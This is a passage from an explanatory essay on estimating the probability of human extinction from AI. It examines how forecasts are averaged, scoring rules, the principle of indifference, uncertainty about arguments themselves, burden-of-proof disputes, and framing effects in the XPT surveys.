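Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7 percent. When the author asked people directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2 percent. The answers behind each average varied widely, so the author borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one person's answer to the first step at random, another person's answer to the next, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. The author ran this 5,000 times.

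The products are mostly low, because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six answers of 60 percent give about 4.7 percent. Changing one of them to 10 percent and another to 100 percent lowers the result to about 1.3 percent, since multiplying by 100 percent leaves a number unchanged. Slightly more than half of the simulated results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were above 50 percent. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

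That conclusion is about the median, and it may well be correct for people who hold these views. The 1.6 percent, however, closely approximates the geometric mean of the odds from all the simulations, converted back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was about 9.7 percent.

A smaller case shows that the chance of a catastrophe is the mean, not the median. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 or 90 percent. The four equally likely products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent, with a median of 9 percent and a mean of 25 percent. Each step has a mean probability of 50 percent, so the chance that both happen is 50 percent of 50 percent, or 25 percent. The mean of the products always equals the product of the means when the steps are independent. If those means stay the same, more uncertainty about the steps can push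 the median as low as you like without changing the chance that both steps happen.

One reader asked the author to check this using the survey. The ordinary averages of the six steps multiplied to 9.74 percent, almost exactly the mean of the simulations, so with ordinary averages it hardly matters whether you average before or after multiplying. The 18.7 percent came from multiplying geometric averages, and the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent appears only when those are used.

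The analogy with aliens fails at the same point. The essay quotes an example by Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin and makes either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none, because that happens half the time. The mean is misleading here because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is whether there are any. In the case of AI, the numbers being averaged are already probabilities of the event in question, so if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3 or 33 percent, the overall risk is 18 percent.

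The geometric mean of odds can be a good way to combine forecasts from several people. Some studies of past forecasting questions have found that it does better than the ordinary mean or the median. It can make sense partly because each person's figure is already an average over that person's own doubts, so the disagreement between people is partly noise. But when the answers represent rival accounts of the world and only one can be right, the ordinary mean is the natural choice, as it was for the bottles.

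This matters when choosing among the three averages of the XPT answers, which put extinction from AI by the end of 2100 at about 9 percent, 1 percent or 0.4 percent. A reader who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to have the correct picture should use the mean, which is the 9 percent figure. But readers need not trust every participant equally, and a few careless high answers can dominate the mean. The median and the geometric mean give those answers less influence, but they do the same to high answers that are well-founded.

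The way the essay mixes people's answers is also a problem. Suppose an optimist gives 10 percent to each of the six steps and a pessimist gives 99 percent to each. The optimist's overall probability is one in a million and the pessimist's is 94 percent. If one of them is right and you can't tell which, the chance of catastrophe is about 47 percent. Simulating people by drawing each step's answer at random from one or the other gives a mean of only 2.6 percent, because most of the simulated people agree with the optimist on at least one or two steps. But someone who is wrong about how hard AI systems are to control is probably wrong about related steps too.

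The author acknowledged that the method depends on the steps being independent, and found only modest correlations in the survey, but these still affected the results. When the author multiplied each person's own six answers together instead of mixing answers from different people, the ordinary mean was about 17.3 percent, nearly twice the simulated mean and slightly above the Future Fund's figure. The geometric mean of the odds also rose, but only to 2.3 percent. The 1.6 percent figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to roughly 7 percent when the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step.

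This doesn't make 17 percent a good estimate. The respondents came from forums where people worry about AI, and they answered questions about a chain that someone else had designed. That design favours a low result, because every step has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. If the survey had listed six things that all had to go right for humanity to keep control, the same simulations would have tended to give a high probability of disaster. Choosing between these lists is a less obvious form of the choice between the logarithms of extinction and survival.

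### What a forecaster should report

Forecasting sites grade people with scoring rules, which are formulas that compare a stated probability with what happened. A rule is proper if forecasters expect the best score from stating their true credence. In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that this assumes the forecaster has a single number in mind. Someone with a wide range of possible values in mind will expect the best score from reporting the mean of the range, though their "true belief", in the everyday sense, might be closer to the median.

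They are right about the incentive. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the mean of a person's range is *m* and they report *q*, their expected penalty is

*m*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *m*)*q*²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *m*. The median doesn't appear in the formula. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the difference can be large. For the spread from one in 10 billion to 1, reporting the mean of 4.3 percent has an expected penalty of about 0.18, and reporting the median of one in 100,000 has an expected penalty of 0.50.

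Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the main text, saying that a forecaster without a precise estimate should rationally choose the higher end of their range, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. In one sense this example fits their claim, because 4.3 percent is higher than 86 percent of the possibilities the forecaster believes in. But the forecaster isn't adding a safety margin. If they faced many unrelated questions with the same spread, and the spread was accurate, about 43 events in every thousand would happen, so a forecast of one in 100,000 would be far too low.

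So reporting the mean doesn't make an estimate too high, but it can easily mislead readers. Someone who hears "4.3 percent" will probably assume the forecaster thinks the danger is about that size. The forecaster may instead think it is probably negligible, with perhaps a one in five chance of being serious. Both views justify the same odds on a single bet, but research could teach the uncertain forecaster much more than someone who is sure of 4.3 percent. It could show that there is almost nothing to worry about, or that the danger is much greater than 4.3 percent. If the true figure became known, the uncertain forecaster would have to lower their estimate about 86 percent of the time, usually by a large factor, but would still have been right to bet at 4.3 percent beforehand.

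## What should ignorance of the mechanism do to the probability?

For most extinction hazards, nobody knows the mechanism, the chain of causes that would kill everyone. Some people conclude that, given this ignorance, we should assign extinction a probability of at least about 1%. Critics reply that this habit makes the estimates too high.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, calls the habit "humility bias" and invents a man called Ed to illustrate it. A friend asks Ed how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have one of its largest eruptions in the next 50 years, and won't let him look anything up. Ed knows hardly anything about volcanoes. He thinks an eruption sounds unlikely, but that it would be overconfident of him to be 99 percent sure it won't happen, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, or 0.007 percent,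 which makes Ed's answer 700 times too high.

Ed could have done better without learning any geology. A 5 percent chance every 50 years means an eruption about once every thousand years, and he would probably have heard of one. But the example is persuasive partly because we already know the answer. If the friend had asked about a hazard with a 30 percent chance, Ed's 5 percent would have been too low. His rule inflates the probabilities of rare events, and people disagree about whether extinction from AI is one of those.

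People can also be very confident that something won't happen without being able to put an exact number on it. titotal's example is Vladimir Putin slipping on a banana peel and dying next year. A more serious example is someone using asteroid-deflection technology to steer an asteroid into Earth, which is possible in principle. According to one forum post, it would be overconfident to put the chance of such misuse this century below one in 10,000. titotal disagrees, because very few people want to kill billions of others, and the plotters would need a lot of money and dozens or hundreds of accomplices. They would also have to make the asteroid hit the Earth, which is harder than making it miss.

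titotal can argue for a low number here because it is fairly clear what the misuse would involve. It is much less clear what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone, or how hard that would be, so this kind of argument can't lower the estimate nearly as far.

### Giving every possibility an equal share

The principle of indifference is an old rule for reasoning in ignorance, under which you assign equal probabilities to possibilities if you know of no reason to favour one over another. It works well for a prize behind one of three doors. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle, warned that it could lead to contradictions.

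If we list two outcomes for this century, extinction and survival, the principle of indifference gives extinction a probability of 50 percent. If we list ten outcomes, only one of which is extinction, it gives 10 percent. Ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either list.

John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, retells Keynes's example of a book you haven't seen. Its cover is either red or not red, so red gets 50 percent. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 50 percent, so the three add up to 150 percent.

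Dividing the possibilities as finely as you can before sharing out the probability does not reliably avoid this problem. Suppose two coins are lying in a display case. They could show no heads, one head or two, which suggests a probability of a third for each. If you tell the coins apart, there are four possibilities, which suggests a quarter for each. But the second answer is right only if somebody tossed the coins. A collector who wanted to show both sides would have put out one head and one tail. So you need to know something about the mechanism before you can tell whether equal shares are right. Colours also have no finest division, since you can split any band of the spectrum again.

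The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with quantities. A factory makes cubes with sides up to a foot long. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot seems to be 1/2. But a cube with a side shorter than half a foot is also one with a face smaller than a quarter of a square foot, and since faces can be up to one square foot, the chance seems to be 1/4. By volume, it seems to be 1/8. The logarithmic scales for extinction and survival conflict for the same reason. In *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel examined attempts to solve a paradox of this kind and concluded that it still refutes the principle as a general rule.

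Norton thinks complete ignorance should not be represented by a probability at all. He argues that if you have no reason to prefer one possibility to another, you should treat them alike, but you can do that without assigning them probabilities that add up to 100 percent. Other critics would use a range, perhaps from 0 to 100 percent. Either approach may describe complete ignorance better than a single number, but neither would help a government much in deciding how much to spend on a danger.

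Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten) recommends a probability of 50 percent under total uncertainty. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a nonsense question that gives nobody a reason to favor either answer. The rule would fail when there are three options, such as whether bloxors are red, black or blue. It also can't supply a probability for extinction, because people know what extinction is and have a good deal of relevant knowledge. Alexander uses the rule mainly to argue that people who choose another number must justify it. His own probability of extinction from AI in that post was 33 percent.

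He also shows how a long list can make a danger seem to disappear. In his example, astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The aliens may be scientists or missionaries, or may want to buy uranium for their reactor, or may have died long ago. You could list a hundred such possibilities. If the aliens kill everyone in only one of them, giving each the same probability puts the danger at 1 percent, and adding another hundred harmless possibilities would halve it.

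Counting past cases doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the cases. Alexander imagines one person pointing out that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone. Another replies that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, and wiped them out every time. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened *N* times in a row, the probability that it happens again is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By that rule, AI has about a 1 percent chance of killing everyone if it counts as a major invention, and about a 93 percent chance if it counts as a more intelligent successor. If it is the first of its kind, *N* is zero and the chance is 50 percent. The claim about our ancestors is doubtful, since a species that gradually evolves into another hasn't been killed by it, but even without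 the 93 percent figure, the estimates still differ widely, at 1 and 50 percent.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ignorance can also be a reason to distrust a very small number. Suppose a report calculates that some experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, let A mean that the argument is sound, and let P(X|A) be the probability of X if A is true. Then the overall probability of disaster is

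P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the probability of disaster, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

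One in 1,000 is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 percent if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions also leave out errors that nobody notices. The flaw can be in the calculation, as when engineers lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. It can also be in the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had overlooked how the lithium-7 in the device would react. Or the underlying theory may be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

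We cannot take extremely small probabilities for risks like these at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below 10^-40. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

How much this matters depends on the risk if the argument fails. The table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

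| Risk of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make an experiment dangerous. If you discovered the flaw, you would mostly go back to whatever you believed before you read the argument. So the formula requires the probability that someone with no good argument either way should assign, which is what we were trying to find. Ord and colleagues say this is the hardest part to estimate. When they applied the formula to the collider, they thought, much like Ed, that it would be "overly bold" to set this probability below 0.15 percent without a substantive argument.

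People objected that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible mechanism for this, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two dangers cancel out. This is a good reason to drop the pencil, but it doesn't show how small the probability of disaster is, since someone who gave both disasters a 1 percent chance could accept it too.

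A participant in the discussion AGB started about humanity's long-term survival suggested a better test, which asks how wrong your picture of the world would have to be for the event to happen. Suppose I take a coin from my pocket and you estimate the chance that it lands heads 30 times in a row. For a fair coin, the chance is about one in a billion. But if even one pocket coin in 10,000 has two heads, the chance is at least one in 10,000, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. You would have to be wrong about very little for the coin to have two heads, but you would have to be wrong about basic physics and chemistry for a philosopher's stone to turn lead into gold, so you can be far more confident that it won't.

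Physics doesn't rule out extinction from AI, so by this test it should get a higher probability than the philosopher's stone. But that alone doesn't justify a probability of 1 percent, because many things that are consistent with physics will never happen.

Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that doubts about an argument could just as well lower a probability as raise it, and they agree that this is true in general. But if an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, practically any other estimate is higher, so doubting the argument nearly always raises the overall probability. For the same reason, doubt lowers a probability that is close to one.

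Their formula therefore lowers the probability taken from an argument that disaster is likely. Suppose someone has read an argument that AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. They think the argument has a one in ten chance of being sound, and without it they would put the risk at one in 10,000. Their overall probability should be about 5 percent. That is far below 50 percent but still 500 times what they would have believed without the argument, and a critic would have to explain why the argument has much less than a one in ten chance of being sound.

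In *x risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell applies similar reasoning to several arguments at once. A person might extrapolate from humanity's record of survival, defer to experts on each hazard, or judge the arguments for each danger directly. Chappell doesn't know which method is best, and some of them give alarming answers, so he spreads his belief over all of them. He thinks anything from roughly 0.1 to 5 percent is reasonable for an existential catastrophe this century, and leans towards 1 percent, though he admits that "these are all basically made-up numbers". These figures cover permanent ruin as well as extinction.

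As with the poisoned wine, one alarming view can account for most of the total probability even if it is probably wrong. But giving a view substantial credence merely because it is one of several isn't justified. That would apply the principle of indifference again, this time to theories.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from model uncertainty. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so a forecaster who allows for this will always end up with a guess. Ord and colleagues would accept that, but think crude guesses are enough to show when a tiny figure is unbelievable. They apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are mistaken and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value,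 the overall risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Many steps and many routes

When people describe a mechanism, the way they describe it affects the probability they arrive at. If a catastrophe needs five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance, its probability is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If it could happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a 1 percent chance, its probability is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 percent. People who think about steps therefore tend to be less alarmed than people who think about routes, though they may be describing the same danger. A complete account would need both, because every route has steps.

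Both calculations assume independence. On the eve of the first Republican debate in 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination. He had listed six stages of the contest and given Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. A 2 percent forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, but titotal thinks Silver probably went wrong by ignoring the correlation between the stages.

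An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10 percent chance at every stage. The chance of surviving the first stage is 50 percent, the same as Silver's figure. But a candidate who survives it is probably strong, and so has an 82 percent chance of surviving the next. The chance of surviving all six stages is about 27 percent.

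Thinking in stages isn't a mistake in itself. As titotal says, someone who ignored the stages would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who led for a while and then faded. Steps can also be negatively correlated. If an early disaster involving AI frightened governments into strict controls, later steps would become less likely, and multiplying the steps' ordinary probabilities would give too high a result.

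Correlation between routes usually lowers the total probability. Suppose each of the ten routes has a 1 percent chance of leading to disaster, but all depend on whether anyone finds a reliable way to control advanced AI, so either all of them lead to disaster or none do. Then the overall chance is only 1 percent.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the idea that an unprecedented disaster must have at least a 1 percent chance. It argues that probabilities in large systems, even very complex ones, are often extremely close to 0 or 1. The simplest example is a run of heads, which has a chance of less than one in a million for 20 coins and less than one in a trillion for 40, but only if the coins are fair and independent. In reply to the general argument, Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, had said that a person's thinking about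 a system is small in scale, however large the system is. He said he is a firm atheist but would not put the chance of changing his mind after long reflection as low as 10^-20. From the New World answers that a large body of evidence can support great confidence, and that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down well before producing anything like superintelligence.

One reader found the case against a floor convincing but still gave extinction a low percentage. Several routes each seemed to deserve a little probability, such as an AI system that learned a goal incompatible with human life or a person who deliberately built a destructive one, and together they added up. The reader then wondered whether good arguments supported each number or only a reluctance to write zero. If it was only reluctance, the total would grow every time someone thought of another story, just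 as the estimated danger from the starship shrank whenever someone thought of another harmless reason for its visit.

### Who has to make the case?

Much of the dispute about ignorance concerns who should have to produce evidence. Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had said that nobody can foresee where a technology as radical as AI will lead. Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and thought that people should go ahead with AI. Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

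Alexander compares this with the early days of the coronavirus, when doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so the lack of evidence was hardly a reason to think it didn't. He agrees that a low base rate can be a good starting point. For example, if there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, because most things don't. But Cowen didn't say which base rate to use for AI, or whether "distant" meant 1 percent or 30 percent.

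Some people put the burden of proof on whoever claims to be nearly certain. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, writes that "reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance" of artificial superintelligence within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. That 1 percent is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance of extinction. If superintelligence also had, say, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the probability of extinction from it would be one in 10,000.

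An AI researcher who writes as fergusq argued in a series of replies in January 2026 that the burden of proof lies on the person making the claim, and that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fergusq said that, out of all possible decades, any single one has far less than a 1 percent chance of being the decade in which superintelligence arrives, so a higher estimate needs strong evidence. But this starting probability depends on how many decades are counted. If superintelligence is sure to arrive within the next ten decades, an even spread gives each decade 10 percent, while spreading it over a thousand decades gives each 0.1 percent.

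Chappell answered that decades aren't all alike, and that superintelligence is much more likely to come soon after a period of surprising progress. fergusq recalled that Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea discussed intelligent machines in the 1840s, after progress that must have seemed very fast to them, and that the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell replied that they could have been 99 percent sure of hitting an obstacle and still have given rapid progress a 1 percent chance. That is a fair answer, though it means that any single disappointment is only weak evidence against a claim of 1 percent.

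David Mathers, another participant, tried to derive a probability of human-level AI in the next decade. If the chance over the next hundred years is 25 percent, it averages 2.5 percent per decade, and making the next decade five times less likely than average leaves 0.5 percent. He conceded that 25 percent might be much too high. He also argued that fergusq could be wrong and should move at least a little towards the view of some leading scientists who disagreed. Yarrow Bouchard objected, asking whether everyone else must give Hinduism at least a 1 percent probability because more than a billion people believe in it. Mathers replied that advanced AI, unlike a supernatural claim, doesn't conflict with known science, and that large companies were spending huge sums on building it.

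Neither side can settle the probability by assigning the burden of proof. A criminal jury may acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty, because the burden of proof determines the verdict when the evidence falls short, not how likely it is that the defendant did it. Similarly, someone may be right to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 percent without having proved that AI is dangerous, or at one in a million without having proved that it is safe.

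### From a probability to a policy

The burden of proof makes more sense as a rule about action, but people's probabilities don't fully determine which actions they support. Chappell wants urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones. fergusq thinks AI safety would be a poor cause for donors even if superintelligence had a 1 percent chance of arriving within a decade, because others already work on it and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet. Vasco Grilo, who analysed the XPT forecasts, guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in 10 million. He still agrees that there should be some investigation and precautions, though he doesn't think more are urgent.

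Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy. They don't object to academics forecasting extinction, or to companies using the results. But they think a government must not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say in a footnote that the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions on AI, so those who want restrictions must answer the worry that their estimates are inflated. They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out as beyond the scope of the essay.

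A reader replied that uncertainty about the future also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. The reader also asked why, if a good policy has to be worthwhile when the risk is negligible, it shouldn't also have to be worthwhile when the risk is high.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends almost the opposite rule, that people should need less evidence to take a warning seriously when the possible outcome is worse. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. The engineers had no large trials either, and officials still had to decide whether to launch. On this view, doing nothing about AI is also a choice that somebody has to justify.

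One objection is that people could then block almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This reply works only if those probabilities are roughly right. If forecasters said 5 percent for the same reason as Ed, the reply would rest on an inflated number.

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule has the opposite weakness. It involves examining the reasons estimates might be too high and setting aside the reasons they might be too low. That may be a sensible way to decide when a government can restrict people, but judging whether the estimates are too high on the whole requires looking at both sets of reasons.

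## How do the question and the choice of respondents change the answer?

While running the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median probability was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he at first wondered what the institute had learned from the superforecasters and experts if it could have just asked random people on the internet.

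The institute then asked the same group a different question. It first showed them the known probabilities of about ten events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the chance of extinction by filling in X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the group's earlier medians, though nobody had told the respondents anything new about AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

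### Which answer was distorted?

titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. In the classic experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

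In the public survey, the examples of lightning deaths and newborns becoming president may have lowered the second set of answers. But thinking in percentages may have raised the first set, as AGB suspected. titotal doesn't decide between these explanations, and concludes only that at least one set of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The public's second set of answers does look too low. The XPT's experts and superforecasters both put extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004 percent by 2100, or 1 in 25,000. They disagreed about AI and nuclear war but agreed on this, probably because natural hazards have left better records. The public's second answer, 1 in 15 million for all causes together, is 600 times lower, so it can be right only if the forecasters overestimated the natural risk by at least that factor.

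Some respondents may not have had a particular number in mind. When the institute removed the lowest examples from the list and asked again, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger says they may be badly miscalibrated, or may only have meant that the risk is very low. Someone answering on a percentage scale might likewise choose 1 percent to mean "very low". In that case, neither number is much evidence of what the person believes.

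The survey can't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, because the institute changed both at once. The respondents were also answering for the second time, and may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answers were too high. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed a better experiment. One group would see the lightning and president examples written as percentages (0.0003 and 0.00001 percent). The other would fill in "1 in X" after seeing only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny answers, the examples would be responsible. Another reader expected the format to matter even with few examples, because 0.1 percent sounds like a low estimate of extinction and 1 in 1,000 sounds high.

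The "1 in X" format also confuses people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes judge a risk by the size of the second number, so that 1 in 700 seems more likely than 1 in 500. Some respondents may have made this mistake, though nobody knows how many. A respondent who did so while trying to express alarm would have written a large X and therefore reported a low probability.

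### Would experts be as easy to move?

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the format had affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public. Most of the experts had already considered the topics and formed views, so the wording was less likely to change their answers. Superforecasters should be more used to working with probabilities, and less likely to interpret the same number differently when it appears in another format.

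A reader agreed, but pointed out that an effect of nearly six orders of magnitude "leaves a lot of room". If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' answers by only three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38 percent to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3 percent to about 1 in 330,000.

The tournament gives some support to the employee's guess. The superforecasters' medians for engineered pathogens and for AI by 2030 were far below 1 percent, so they were able to use very small numbers. A reluctance to go below 1 percent therefore can't explain their median of 0.38 percent for AI by 2100. The format could still have influenced them to a lesser degree, but only a test would show whether it did. At the time of Karger's interview, the institute hadn't tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters.

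Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She thought stings probably killed more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The example *raised* her estimate by a factor of at least 14 and brought it close to the right answer, which is around 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez knew something about allergies and storms, so she had a reason to put one risk above the other. It is much harder to say whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a death from lightning.

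Questions of this kind have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which way of asking works best. Karger described a large ongoing experiment that had so far collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some methods were producing more accurate low probabilities than others, but he wasn't sure the result would hold up.

### What people mean by a number

People sometimes state a large probability when they mean a small one. Karger recalls a New York Times podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said it wasn't zero, but maybe 15 percent.

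An answer of 50 percent is especially hard to interpret. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer "50" mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. They found more of these answers when people had to produce a number themselves than when they were given a scale. For a rare event, a few such answers can raise the mean estimate a lot. If 2 percent of respondents say 50 percent because they don't know, they add a percentage point to the mean.

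The outcomes that a question brings to mind also affect the answer. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. The event is the same, but answers leaned towards a half under the first wording, which suggests two possibilities, and towards a seventh under the second, which suggests seven. People seem to start by giving each possibility an equal probability, as in the principle of indifference, and then adjust too little for what they know. "Will humanity go extinct?" suggests only two outcomes, so this habit would raise the answer, and listing more outcomes would probably lower it.

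People usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge its possible causes separately. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students put the probability of an unnatural cause at 32 percent, while the true figure was about 8 percent. The average estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes, judged one at a time, added up to 53 percent.

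Someone who estimates extinction risk by adding up separate hazards could easily make the same mistake. But it doesn't explain the XPT's headline figures, because participants gave a separate answer for extinction from any cause. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural causes add up to less than 0.5 percent, and their median for all causes was 1 percent. Medians don't have to add up, and this list leaves out some causes, but there is no sign here that splitting the risk into separate causes inflated the total.

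Asking people about an unlikely event may make them think it more probable. Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) say in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually ignore such events, treating their probability as zero, but give them too much weight once asked. Every survey about extinction has to raise the subject, so this may inflate the estimates in all of them. One reader of the post thought that people who believe 0.000001 percent are much more likely to say 0.001 percent than the reverse, because we so rarely think about anything that unlikely. That is plausible, though the public survey suggests that giving examples can lower people's estimates.

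### Which event do forecasters have in mind?

Before the XPT, estimates of the risk from AI used definitions that ranged from people finding AI annoying to everyone dying. The organisers spent about six months writing precise definitions. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post by Morris, suspected that many forecasters were picturing something less severe than extinction. The tournament's question required the death of more than 99.9999 percent of people, but a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion would leave 800,000 alive. If Grilo is right, a forecaster could have judged the chance of a terrible disaster accurately and still have given much too high a figure for extinction. He suggested asking about several intermediate levels of loss to see whether people distinguish them.

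The deadline can change how much people seem to disagree. In a later project, the institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical of the danger. It asked them about a group of bad outcomes that included extinction and cases where AI halved the population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The worried group gave such outcomes a 40 percent chance over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics 30 percent. So some low estimates for this century come from people who think the danger is real but further away.

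Answers also depend on what respondents assume. The XPT's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 when they were asked to assume that someone would develop a very advanced AI system by 2070. A person who makes that assumption without stating it will give a higher answer than someone who doesn't make it, even if they agree about everything else.

### Random error near zero

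Estimates of a small probability can be too high on average even if nobody has a bias in either direction. Suppose the right probability is 0.1 percent. Half the respondents are wrong by a factor of ten on the high side and say 1 percent, and the other half are wrong by a factor of ten on the low side and say 0.01 percent. Their mean is

(1% + 0.01%) / 2 = 0.505%,

about five times the right answer. The high answers are too high by 0.9 percentage points and the low ones are too low by only 0.09, so they don't cancel out.

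More realistic errors have a similar effect. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, the answers follow a bell curve centred on the right answer of 0.1 percent, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of ten of it. The mean is then about 1.2 percent, twelve times the right answer. The median stays close to 0.1 percent if there are many answers, because about as many are too low as too high.

Careless answers distort the mean even more. If the true probability is 0.1 percent and 98 percent of people give exactly that answer, but the rest misread the question and answer at random between 0 and 100 percent, the mean is about 1.1 percent. Careless answers can barely lower the mean in this case, since nobody can be more than 0.1 percentage points too low. When the true probability is close to 100 percent, they pull the mean down instead.

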